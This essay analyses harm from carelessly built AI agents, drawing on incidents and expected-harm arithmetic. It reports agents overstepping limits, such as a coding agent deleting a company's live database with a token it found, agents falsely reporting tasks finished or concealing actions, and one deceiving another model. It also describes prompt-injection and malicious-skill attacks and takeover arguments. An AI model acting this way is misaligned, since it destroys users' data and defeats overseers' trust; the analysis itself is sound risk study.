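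The causes of the original flaws also suggest that beginners' mistakes are a small part of the problem. The agent introduced most of the flaws by itself. Only about 7 per cent came from an unsafe instruction in the project or from a step that the agent had left to the user, such as keeping a file of passwords out of the public copy of the code. The true share of unsafe instructions may be higher, because the researchers could see only those that had survived in the project. In about a fifth of the experimental runs in which a flaw came back, the agent mentioned the risk in its output, usually as a warning or a comment in the code, but delivered the insecure version anyway.

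Experience would help mainly at that point. An experienced developer can understand such a warning and insist on a fix, whereas a beginner may not know that it matters. But this helps only if the developer reads the agent's output, and even an experienced one may not. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey by the magazine *WIRED*, which found that programmers with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be optimistic about vibe coding. Optimism may well make people check less, but the survey measured opinions, not what people did with the code.

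Professionals make similar mistakes with agents. The two commercial products that IBM's testers broke into came from teams with formal security reviews. Krebs on Security describes assistants like OpenClaw as popular with developers and IT workers, so the owners of the exposed servers were not necessarily beginners. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her inbox. Although she presumably knew the difference better than almost anyone, she had relied on an instruction when she needed to restrict the agent's permissions.

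A direct test would give beginners and trained developers the same tool and the same task, perhaps building the shop owner's mail assistant, and compare the permissions, isolation and approval steps of the agents they built. Beginners would probably do worse, because several parts of P require knowing that a danger exists. But if trained developers in a hurry do nearly as badly, the number of carelessly built agents depends less on how many beginners there are than on how many people, whatever their training, deploy an agent as soon as it works.

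## How a carelessly built agent causes harm

Most carelessly built agents probably never do much harm. When one does, it may have made a mistake that did serious damage because of the permissions it had. It may also have come under an outsider's control, obeyed someone it shouldn't have, misled someone, or failed along with many other agents that rely on the same component. These cases differ in who bears the loss and how large it can be.

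### A mistake with wide permissions

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

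1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes before they go live.
2. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, that would let it do this, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.
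4. It sent Railway a single command. Railway's system accepted the token, asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so those were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

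Crane and Cursor had both given the agent rules against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weaker evidence than the record of the agent's commands. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* cites research in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they had reached their answers.

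Railway recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion commands from programs took effect at once. The company has since added the same delay to those commands. Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

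PocketOS and its customers suffered more than 30 hours of disruption and a lot of manual work, which falls short of serious harm. Nothing in the agent's design limited the damage. Without Railway's off-site copies, a group of businesses would have permanently lost three months of records, which would arguably have been comparable to a major breach.

The PocketOS agent also needed none of the scarce resources an attack requires. It was already inside the company's systems, so r, the effort of reaching a target, was zero. Relying on that access also limited the damage to what PocketOS itself could reach. The maximum damage from such an accident depends less on the model's hacking ability than on what the careless deployer controls, so the same nine seconds could have done more harm at a hospital or a payment company.

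Crane is not a typical beginner, since he runs a software company, paid for a leading model and wrote safety rules. But he also stored a token without knowing what it could do and had no recent backup outside Railway. He lists other accidents with Cursor, including one in which a user asked it to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, an operating system and personal files. In another, a user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane was angry with Cursor and chose cases that supported his complaint, so his list doesn't show how common such accidents are.

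### Control by an outsider

The company behind Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and nothing checked the titles for hostile content. Krebs on Security, drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, reports that in early 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in a report's title, then exploited several other weaknesses until Cline's release process published a tampered version as an official update. The update put a copy of OpenClaw, with full access to the machine, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

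The people who installed the update had done nothing unusual. They hadn't set up the agent that caused the trouble, and narrow permissions on their own agents wouldn't have protected them. In the PocketOS case, the deployer shared the loss with its customers, but here almost all of the exposure fell on outsiders.

Nobody has put a figure on the damage. Full access to thousands of machines is on the scale of a major breach, but the known consequence is an unwanted program, OpenClaw, which isn't malicious in itself. The careless agent only gave a human attacker a way in. The attacker planned the operation and found and exploited the other weaknesses, so the case doesn't show that such an agent could have done the same damage alone.

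Malicious skills get in another way, when the owner installs them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, trace the problem to how the skill format handles consent. Once a user approves a skill, the agent treats the skill's instructions as if they had the user's authority, and the skill's scripts can read files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025 security researchers demonstrated working ransomware that exploited this.

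ChatGPT's plugins, an earlier way of extending AI systems, had more protection than skills do. OpenAI introduced them in 2023 and shut them down in 2024. They ran on their makers' servers and could perform only the operations they declared in advance, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. But writing one required programming, and few people used them. Anyone can write a skill in ordinary language, and the main marketplaces require no security review. A skill also doesn't have to state what it needs to access, so an owner who puts it in a sandbox can't easily tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough.

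In February 2026, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large marketplace and used them to steal login credentials. How much a malicious skill can steal depends on where it runs. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can have all the user's privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation.

Hijacking an agent takes an attacker, but not necessarily a skilled one. Krebs on Security cites a February report by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, about an apparently low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The attacker looked for exposed administration pages and weak passwords, and moved on whenever a target was well defended. The exposed OpenClaw pages that O'Reilly found are the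 same kind of target, although the FortiGate devices were not agents. The security firm Orca adds that an intruder already inside a company's network may be able to go further by planting instructions in text that the company's agents read. Orca sells protection against such attacks, but the mechanism it describes is ordinary prompt injection.

### Obeying or deceiving the wrong people

An agent can also do damage because someone asks it to. *Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed test of this. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that belonged to members of the research team. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. People could contact the agents by e-mail or through the chat service Discord.

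The agents had an unrestricted command line, sometimes with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers deliberately went beyond OpenClaw's default settings and ignored its advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. The experiment therefore fairly represents a very carelessly built agent, but not the average OpenClaw installation.

The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches. Agents disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities, used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In some cases, outsiders partly took over a system. Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they had not.

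The case of the disabled e-mail client shows how such a failure develops. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed. She then asked it to delete the related e-mail. Ash had no tool for this, and after she kept pressing, it proposed a "nuclear" solution of resetting the whole local mail account. It asked for her approval twice, and she gave it both times. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check whether the secret was gone.

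Ash asked for approval before an action that was hard to reverse, as a secured agent should, but it asked the wrong person. An approval step limits the damage only if the harness can identify the owner and rejects approval from anyone else. A name shown in a chat window isn't enough, since anyone can copy it.

Some protections worked. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' computers and files, and the study's timeline lists four of its cases as defensive. The agents were also less dangerous because they rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. One agent, told to check e-mail and reply when appropriate, needed several days of correction because it kept answering messages it had already answered. A better model would remove much of the protection that comes from an agent's limitations.

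Nobody outside the experiment suffered a loss, so this was not serious harm. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example of each, and didn't try to measure how often agents fail. Their testers were experts looking for weaknesses, whereas most strangers who write to an ordinary person's agent want an answer to their question.

Outside the laboratory, an AI agent published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. The damage to his reputation is hard to price, but it is well below the threshold for serious harm.

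Agents may also mislead their own users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against the user's wishes. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and concealed something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively switched off monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

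This is more reassuring for companies than for amateurs, because a carelessly built agent usually has no monitoring except occasional checks by its owner. The cases also don't represent ordinary use, since METR found 18 of them in its own tests and took 21 from Anthropic's reports on new models. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. Most of the evidence for deception therefore comes from professional developers who looked for it, and an amateur's agent might do the same things without anybody noticing.

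### Many agents failing together

Accidents like the one at PocketOS happen one at a time, but a shared component can make many agents fail at once. In July 2026, a campaign of malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, according to Li and colleagues. The skills collected credentials from developers' computers and from the machines that companies use to build and test programs automatically. The credentials were for cloud services, remote access to servers and publishing software.

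There must be fewer victims than installations, since one developer or company may have installed the skills many times, and some installations will have exposed nothing useful. But if only one installation in a hundred exposed a working credential, the thieves would have obtained about 17,000. The campaign very probably reached the level of serious harm, which makes it the largest of these cases. Here too, people did the harm through agents. A malicious ordinary software package could have stolen the same credentials, although skills gave the thieves a new group of users who install things without reading them.

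Moltbook had a similar weakness. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz could alter live posts on the site, so a single planted instruction might have reached a very large number of agents. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so the number of people at risk was far smaller than the number of agents. Moltbook fixed the flaw soon after Wiz reported it.

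Shared components also make past safety a poor guide to future risk. Suppose 10,000 carelessly built agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad failure each year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each year, and a year with fifty failures is practically impossible. If they all depend on one component with the same chance of failing, the average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 fail together about once in a thousand years and none fail in the other years. An owner of one of these agents would learn almost nothing about the risk from three years without a failure.

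Railway's interface was also a shared component, so an agent with a similar token could have deleted any other customer's volume just as quickly. For the same reason, the company was then able to remove much of that danger for all its customers with one change.

### What the incidents are evidence of

Marcus blames the combination of amateurs and immature tools. He thinks coding agents can be astonishing in the hands of skilled people who check their work closely, but that amateurs who use them are "asking for trouble". At PocketOS, Crane had relied on written instructions, which turned out to be "advisory, not enforcing". Marcus argues more generally that nobody can trust a system that doesn't reliably follow its own rules. He expects people will eventually lose their lives.

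The PocketOS case supports Marcus's point about rules better than his point about amateurs. Someone with more experience than Crane might have kept an independent backup, but the rules would have been just as unreliable for an expert. Marcus's conclusion that such a system can't be trusted at all is too strong, because safety doesn't have to depend on the agent following rules. If the token had covered only web addresses, the database would have survived even if the agent had ignored every rule.

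In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) goes much further, arguing that an AI takeover is getting nearer and that advanced AI development should be halted worldwide. He calls three incidents from early 2026 a pattern: the agent that attacked the software engineer, the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. David Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

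The three incidents show agents doing things that the people in charge didn't want, but not escaping control in the sense that a takeover requires. Yue, for example, managed to stop hers. METR reviewed its own, larger collection of incidents with this danger in mind. Some approached the severity needed to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without permission. But METR judged that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

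Krueger's argument about an AI takeover rests mainly on other premises, above all that AI systems will keep getting more capable and that nobody knows how to make them safe. Those premises may be right, but an agent deleting an inbox is little evidence for them. His stronger point is that developers have no general duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate them, so the record, which contains no disaster, may be incomplete.

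In a podcast in April 2026, Newport rejects the idea that agents are rebelling. He criticises a *Guardian* article about an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that CLTR found nearly 700 incidents of "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the number of credible incidents increased 4.9-fold over that time. CLTR counted cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions, or covertly or deceptively.

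The incidents came from posts on X, and Newport thinks the posts explain the increase. The increase began in late January, when people started building their own agents with OpenClaw. The highest peak came around 24 February, when news outlets were reporting on Yue's inbox. Newport thinks the study recorded the arrival of a new product and a trend of complaining about it.

His objection to the trend is sound. The number of posts depends on how many agents are running, how often each one misbehaves and how many owners write about it. If five times as many people run agents, there will be about five times as many incidents even if the agents behave as before. A count of posts can't separate these causes. That would take a measure such as incidents per thousand hours of use, with the same definition of an incident throughout.

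Newport overstates how much OpenClaw explains. Common Dreams describes a case from the same study in which Claude Code, a commercial product, got Google's Gemini to transcribe a video by making it appear that the user had a hearing impairment. The study period also began before OpenClaw's launch, and a 4.9-fold increase implies that some misbehaviour was already occurring. Homemade agents may well account for most of the rise, but products from large companies also misbehave.

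If Newport is right about the cause, his account strengthens the argument about inexperienced developers. He says the trouble came from people who gave homemade agents access to their computers and hoped for the best, which is very close to the definition of a carelessly built agent. Marcus largely agrees with him on this, and both disagree with Krueger about whether the results look like the beginning of a loss of control.

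Newport attributes the mistakes to how language models work. A model continues text plausibly, so a harness that requests a plan gets text that reads like one. Nothing in that process reliably checks each step against the goal or the rules. He considers programming an exception, because an agent that writes code has few possible actions, many examples to draw on and tests that reveal errors. The PocketOS case fits this account well, because the coding agent caused the damage when it stopped editing code and sent a command to a hosting company, where no test could catch the error first.

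After the attack on Hugging Face, Newport shifted the blame to AI companies that connect such loops to powerful tools and let them run unsupervised for long periods. This fits the later evidence better than his April emphasis on amateurs. Scientific American says that an agent with a broad goal and access to the real world can do damage without any agenda of its own. It adds that even AISI had no purpose-built system for watching its July tests as they ran.

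### OpenAI's scan of its coding agents

Newport cites a scan in which OpenAI found no high-severity incident in tens of millions of coding-agent records, the largest piece of evidence that serious incidents are rare. If 10 million independent records contain no incidents, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion records could contain about 300 incidents, so serious incidents could happen regularly across society even if any one user rarely sees one.

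The significance of the result depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as high severity. Zero is impressive if the category includes a deleted customer database, but if it covers only something like an agent breaking out of its sandbox, any number of accidents like the one at PocketOS could still have happened. The scan would also have to recognise an incident from the record alone. In the PocketOS case, the decisive entry would be a valid token, a routine-looking command and a reply that it had worked. The command itself would not show that a group of rental firms had just lost their bookings.

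A scan of one provider's agents also provides little information about the agents in dispute. OpenAI holds no records of an OpenClaw agent that runs on another company's model, and there may be no records at all of an open-weight model running on a private computer. The scan is good evidence that a professionally built coding agent rarely does something terrible, but it doesn't measure how often a carelessly built one does.

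### From frequent small losses to a catastrophe

The table sets the worst recorded loss on each route beside what would have to be added to make it catastrophic.

| Route | Worst recorded loss | Serious harm? | Missing for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | PocketOS: over 30 hours of disruption, data recovered | No, but it came close | Control of a vital system, and damage that nobody can undo in time |
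| Hijacking | Cline: an unwanted agent on thousands of systems | By level of access, yes; by known damage, unclear | An attacker who wants destruction and reaches machines that control something vital |
| Wrong person | A mail account in an experiment; an attack on an engineer's reputation | No | Authority over other people's safety, or the ability to resist being shut down |
| Shared component | Over 1.7 million installations of malicious skills | Very probably | The same as for hijacking, at many vital organisations at once |

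To be catastrophic, damage has to hit something vital, hit many places at once, or continue after people try to stop it. Small losses don't become a catastrophe just by adding up. If a million accidents cost $500 each, the total would be $500 million, but hospitals and power stations would keep running. The record contains very little damage that hit something vital or continued after people tried to stop it.

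Marcus's prediction is the easiest to believe in this dispute, because an ordinary mistake can kill someone if it happens in the wrong place. For example, an agent with access to a clinic's records might delete a warning about a patient's allergy. The model would need no new ability to do this, only a deployer who connects it to the records. One such death would be terrible but not catastrophic in the sense used here. Krueger's prediction requires agents that can survive a determined attempt to stop them, and none of the careless agents in these cases did that.

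On D > S, these incidents mostly support the weaker form of the reply, because careless agents do cause real losses and give attackers a way in. The stronger form requires a careless agent that could do serious harm by itself, even if its builder has no unusual access. PocketOS is the closest case, because thousands of small companies have the same kind of access to their customers' data. If permanently losing such data counts as serious harm, it is reasonable to say that D is already below S for those companies, and that PocketOS was lucky to have the hosting company it did.

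The larger disaster that would require the fewest new steps is one in which attackers hijack agents through a shared component. Attackers have already used skills to collect credentials on a large scale. Some of the affected developers presumably maintain software that essential services use, but in none of these cases did a stolen credential lead to the failure of such a service. An attacker would still have to find the right credentials, get past the other defences and prefer destruction to money. The careless agent that is hijacked first wouldn't need to be especially capable, since the one at Cline only had to read the title of a bug report.

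## Putting numbers on the comparison

Suppose that a dangerous agent costs a hundred times as much to build as a secured one. D > S is then true by a wide margin, but it still doesn't tell anyone how much harm to expect next year. That depends on how many agents of each kind there are, how often they do harm and how much each case costs:

expected yearly harm = Σ (N × p × L).

For each kind of agent, N is the number deployed, p is the chance that a given one causes a harmful failure within a year, and L is the average loss when it does. Σ means adding up the results for all kinds. For dangerous agents, a "failure" includes a deliberate attack. N is easier to think of here as the number of groups able to build such an agent, because a single group can run hundreds of copies.

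Analysts of cyber-attacks use the same structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results for the different kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year.

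Difficulty mainly affects N. A high D means that few groups can build a dangerous agent, while a low C and a high P mean that many people deploy careless ones. But a better model that lowers D will probably raise p and L as well. In the nine kinds of attack that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI increased the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage, and no single factor dominated.

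### An example with invented inputs

All the inputs in this example are invented round numbers. Suppose people run one million careless agents. Each has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful failure in a year, and the average failure costs $2,000:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 million a year.

Suppose also that ten groups can build a dangerous agent, and that each has a 10 per cent chance in any year of causing $500 million of damage with it:

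10 × 0.10 × $500 million = $500 million a year.

There are 100,000 careless agents for every capable group, but the groups' expected harm is 25 times as large. The careless agents would cause as much expected harm as the groups only if their average loss rose to $50,000. Secured agents would add little, since a million of them that failed as often as the careless ones, but never lost more than $50 per failure, would add at most $500,000.

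The damage from careless agents also varies less from year to year than the damage from dangerous ones. If careless agents fail independently, most years will have between about 9,800 and 10,200 failures. The ten groups will make no attacks in about 35 per cent of years. Someone who looks only at one of those years will see $20 million of damage from careless agents and none from dangerous ones, and may conclude that careless agents are the bigger problem.

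### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the example | Careless agents, per year | Capable groups, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $500 million |
| Careless failures cost $50,000 on average | $500 million | $500 million |
| A shared flaw can hit many careless agents at once | $120 million | $500 million |
| 100 groups can build a dangerous agent | $20 million | $5 billion |
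| Careless agents help attackers get in | $20 million | $750 million |

Suppose a single shared flaw has a 5 per cent chance each year of hitting 200,000 of the careless agents and costing each owner $10,000. The event would cost $2 billion, so it adds $100 million a year to the expected loss from careless agents, which is still well below the expected loss from the capable groups. But the event would do four times as much damage as one group's attack, and there is a 60 per cent chance that a decade passes without it.

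Insurers worry about such events. An insurer that charged every owner the expected loss would collect $120 a year from each, or $120 million in total, and one such event would use up almost 17 years of premiums. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, says in AI Central's *The coverage gap* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an Aon executive who says they could not absorb 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations.

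A shared flaw on this scale is plausible. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw installations open to the internet and judged 63 per cent of those it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. That is about 25,000 agents, though they may not all have the same flaw.

The number of capable groups has a larger effect. If 100 groups can build a dangerous agent instead of ten, and nothing else changes, their expected harm is $5 billion a year. Suppose securing an agent takes $2,000 of work, and the cost of building a dangerous one falls from $2 million to $200,000 as capable models become easier to get. The number of groups able to afford one might then rise from ten to 100. D would still be a hundred times S, but the expected harm would have increased tenfold.

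The newcomers might be less determined or less able than the original ten. If each of the 90 had a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing $100 million of damage, they would add an expected $180 million a year, which is still nine times what the million careless agents cost.

The calculation so far treats careless agents and dangerous ones as separate problems, but attackers can use a careless agent's access and credentials to get into an organisation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that their activity may then look normal because the agent is authorised to do the same things. That gives them more time to do damage.

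Suppose this help raises each group's yearly chance of a successful attack from 10 to 15 per cent. The expected harm from their attacks rises to $750 million. The extra $250 million is more than twelve times the damage the careless agents do directly, although most people would blame all of it on the attackers. If easier access also let five more groups mount such an attack, the total would be $1.125 billion. In that case, securing ordinary agents would do more good by keeping attackers out than by preventing the agents' own mistakes.

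### Why an average can mislead

When the average loss is $2,000, a typical failure may cost less. Out of 10,000 failures, 9,999 might cost $1,000 each and one might cost $10 million. A researcher who studied 300 of them at random would have a 97 per cent chance of missing the large one and would then put the average at $1,000. If the large one cost $490 million instead, the average would be $50,000, and the careless agents would match the ten groups even though the other failures still cost $1,000 each.

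Real losses from computer crime and accidents seem to follow a similar pattern. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the chance of an incident compromising at least V people's identities is proportional to 1/V^0.7. Incidents ten times as large are then about five times as rare, so together they compromise about twice as many identities, and the total doubles again with each further tenfold increase in size. The average therefore depends mostly on the few largest incidents, and it rises as the record gets longer. A record ten times as long would contain about 27 times the losses, so the average incident would be about 2.7 times as large.

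*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports a similar pattern in financial losses across business sectors from 2008 to 2020. The average loss is infinite in the mathematical model, but real losses have a maximum. Maillart and Sornette found that this maximum depends on the size of the organisation: an organisation ten times as large can lose about twenty times as many identities. The real average is therefore finite, but it depends on a maximum that a short record is unlikely to include.

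The exact pattern is uncertain. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites research by Edwards and colleagues that fits a log-normal curve to the size of data breaches, which also allows for very large losses but has a finite average. None of these studies concerns AI agents, but they suggest that an estimate of L from a few hundred agent incidents will probably be too low.

### Published figures for the invented inputs

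The number of agents is the easiest input to replace, although UK AISI says that little public data exists on where and how people deploy them. It counted 177,436 published tools that agents can use, but this doesn't give the number of agents, because an agent may use many tools and share them with other agents. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 750 technology managers by the software company Gravitee. The survey puts the number of agents at large American and British firms at about 7.2 million, of which about 2.4 million act without approval.

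If there were 2.4 million careless agents instead of one million, their expected harm would be $48 million a year, still less than a tenth of the capable groups'. The substitution is rough because an agent that acts without approval may run in a well-isolated environment, and the survey leaves out agents that people run at home.

OpenClaw fits the argument better, but nobody seems to know how many people run it. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reports more than 100,000 users on a single Tencent cloud service by early March. Most other counts cover only installations that outsiders can see. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 of these on 31 January. An article on longform.social compares Censys' count of 63,070 on 31 March with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 in February, and explains that the companies used different methods at different times. It adds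 that closing the relevant port removes a machine from the headline count but doesn't necessarily make it safe.

The failure rate is much harder to find. At the invented rate of 1 per cent, a million agents would fail 10,000 times a year. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, searched 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an agent harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. We can't tell from this count whether the true rate is far below 1 per cent or the public record misses nearly all failures.

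Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a security company, and believe that organisations keep many cases quiet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the AI Incident Database, one of their sources, is not a representative sample because it relies on voluntary reports. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed installations it found, or 1.4 per cent, to earlier breach activity. That figure doesn't directly measure the rate, because it doesn't show that the agents caused those breaches or how many happen in a year.

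The available figures for the average loss are individual bills and averages for a different kind of event. Halamish and Tokarev list a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by repeating a failed step, and three agents that got stuck in loops and ran up bills of $47,000 each. Those three bills are close to the $50,000 average loss at which careless agents match the ten groups, but people probably reported them because they were unusually large.

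IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. Most failures of careless agents are not data breaches, so this figure can't simply replace the $2,000. But if 1% of the 10,000 failures led to breaches of average cost, those 100 breaches would cost $499 million, almost exactly as much as the ten groups. The comparison can therefore depend entirely on what share of failures become breaches, which nobody appears to have measured.

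IBM's survey can't be used to estimate that share because it covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach. About one in five of them reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026), but this isn't the chance that an organisation with an agent will have such an incident. Someone like the owner of the ceramics shop also has far less to lose than most companies in the survey.

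Nobody seems to have counted the groups able to build a dangerous agent, or measured how likely they are to use one. Anterola and colleagues start instead from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The invented $500 million is a thousandth of the central estimate. They also cite the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the worldwide estimate. Much of the difference is probably unreported crime, so a calculation using only reported losses could be badly wrong.

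Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm a model would add if it could sometimes complete AISI's 32-step attack. They calculate that keeping the additional harm below $1 billion a year would mean limiting access to about 1.5 per cent of what the public would otherwise have. That implies roughly $67 billion a year with full public access, more than 130 times the invented figure for the ten groups. However, the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricted access are their own assumptions, and the estimate covers any criminal use of the model. It is more useful for showing how much reasonable-looking estimates can differ than for predicting how much harm to expect.

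Expert judgement doesn't remove the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack, let them discuss their differences, and asked again. The experts disagreed much more about the factors that N and L depend on (the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage) than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

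Reuters found that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI, even though they have money at stake. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that data on the frequency and size of losses are missing. The data may also be hard to collect because agents often leave too little evidence to reconstruct what they did, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out.

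### Catastrophic harm

Better incident data would not be enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because a short record without one is compatible with very different levels of risk. Two years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent likely if the annual chance were 5 per cent, and almost certain if it were 0.1 per cent.

Extrapolating from smaller losses doesn't solve this, because a catastrophe would need conditions that small incidents lack, such as an agent in control of something vital. Records of deleted inboxes contain almost no information about how likely those conditions are. Anterola and colleagues also applied their formula to biological weapons, but concluded that the evidence was too thin for a numerical estimate.

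The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) does put a figure on L, estimating in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry think such warnings are exaggerated to promote new products. Even if the figure is right, the expected loss also depends on p, and existing records aren't enough to distinguish a 1 per cent yearly chance from a 0.1 per cent one. The expected yearly loss is $1 billion at 1 per cent, twice that of the ten groups, but $100 million at 0.1 per cent, a fifth of theirs.

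A dollar total also leaves out deaths unless someone puts a price on them. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, avoids pricing deaths by defining catastrophic risk as either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An estimate of expected harm could likewise report money and lives separately.

### When D > S is reassuring

D > S could be true in every row of the table of variations, even though the combined expected harm ranges from $520 million to about $5 billion. A high D is reassuring only if it stays high enough to keep the number of capable groups very small, and if those groups rarely want to do harm. A large gap between D and S is not very reassuring if D is falling quickly or if a single group could cause a catastrophe.

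For ordinary agents, the reassurance depends on how many owners secure them. If owners secured 900,000 of the million careless agents in the example, the remaining 100,000 would cause about $2 million in direct damage a year. Even widespread protection could fail if most agents relied on the same flawed component, or if the remaining careless ones held credentials to important systems.

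## Measures that change the balance

Model providers, makers of agent frameworks and lawmakers can all change how much harm agents do, but they affect different parts of the comparison. A provider that withholds a dangerous ability raises D. A framework that turns its sandbox on by default lowers S. It also reduces the number of careless agents, because owners don't have to know that a sandbox is needed.

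### Refusals, monitoring and restricted access

The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Providers can also monitor accounts and ban offenders, or offer their strongest models only to organisations they have approved. These measures raise g, the difficulty of getting a capable model without safeguards. They also hinder honest users, because a company that wants to test its own network makes much the same requests as an attacker.

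Refusals have a limit that better training may not remove. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who asks a model to study an employee's social media posts and then to write a persuasive e-mail. Neither request is malicious alone. The harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's own software, so the model can't distinguish phishing from marketing. It could do so better if it had much more information about its users, but that information could itself be stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals hinder casual offenders. The extortion case that Anthropic reported in 2025 fits their argument, because the criminal used a commercial agent with its safeguards in place.

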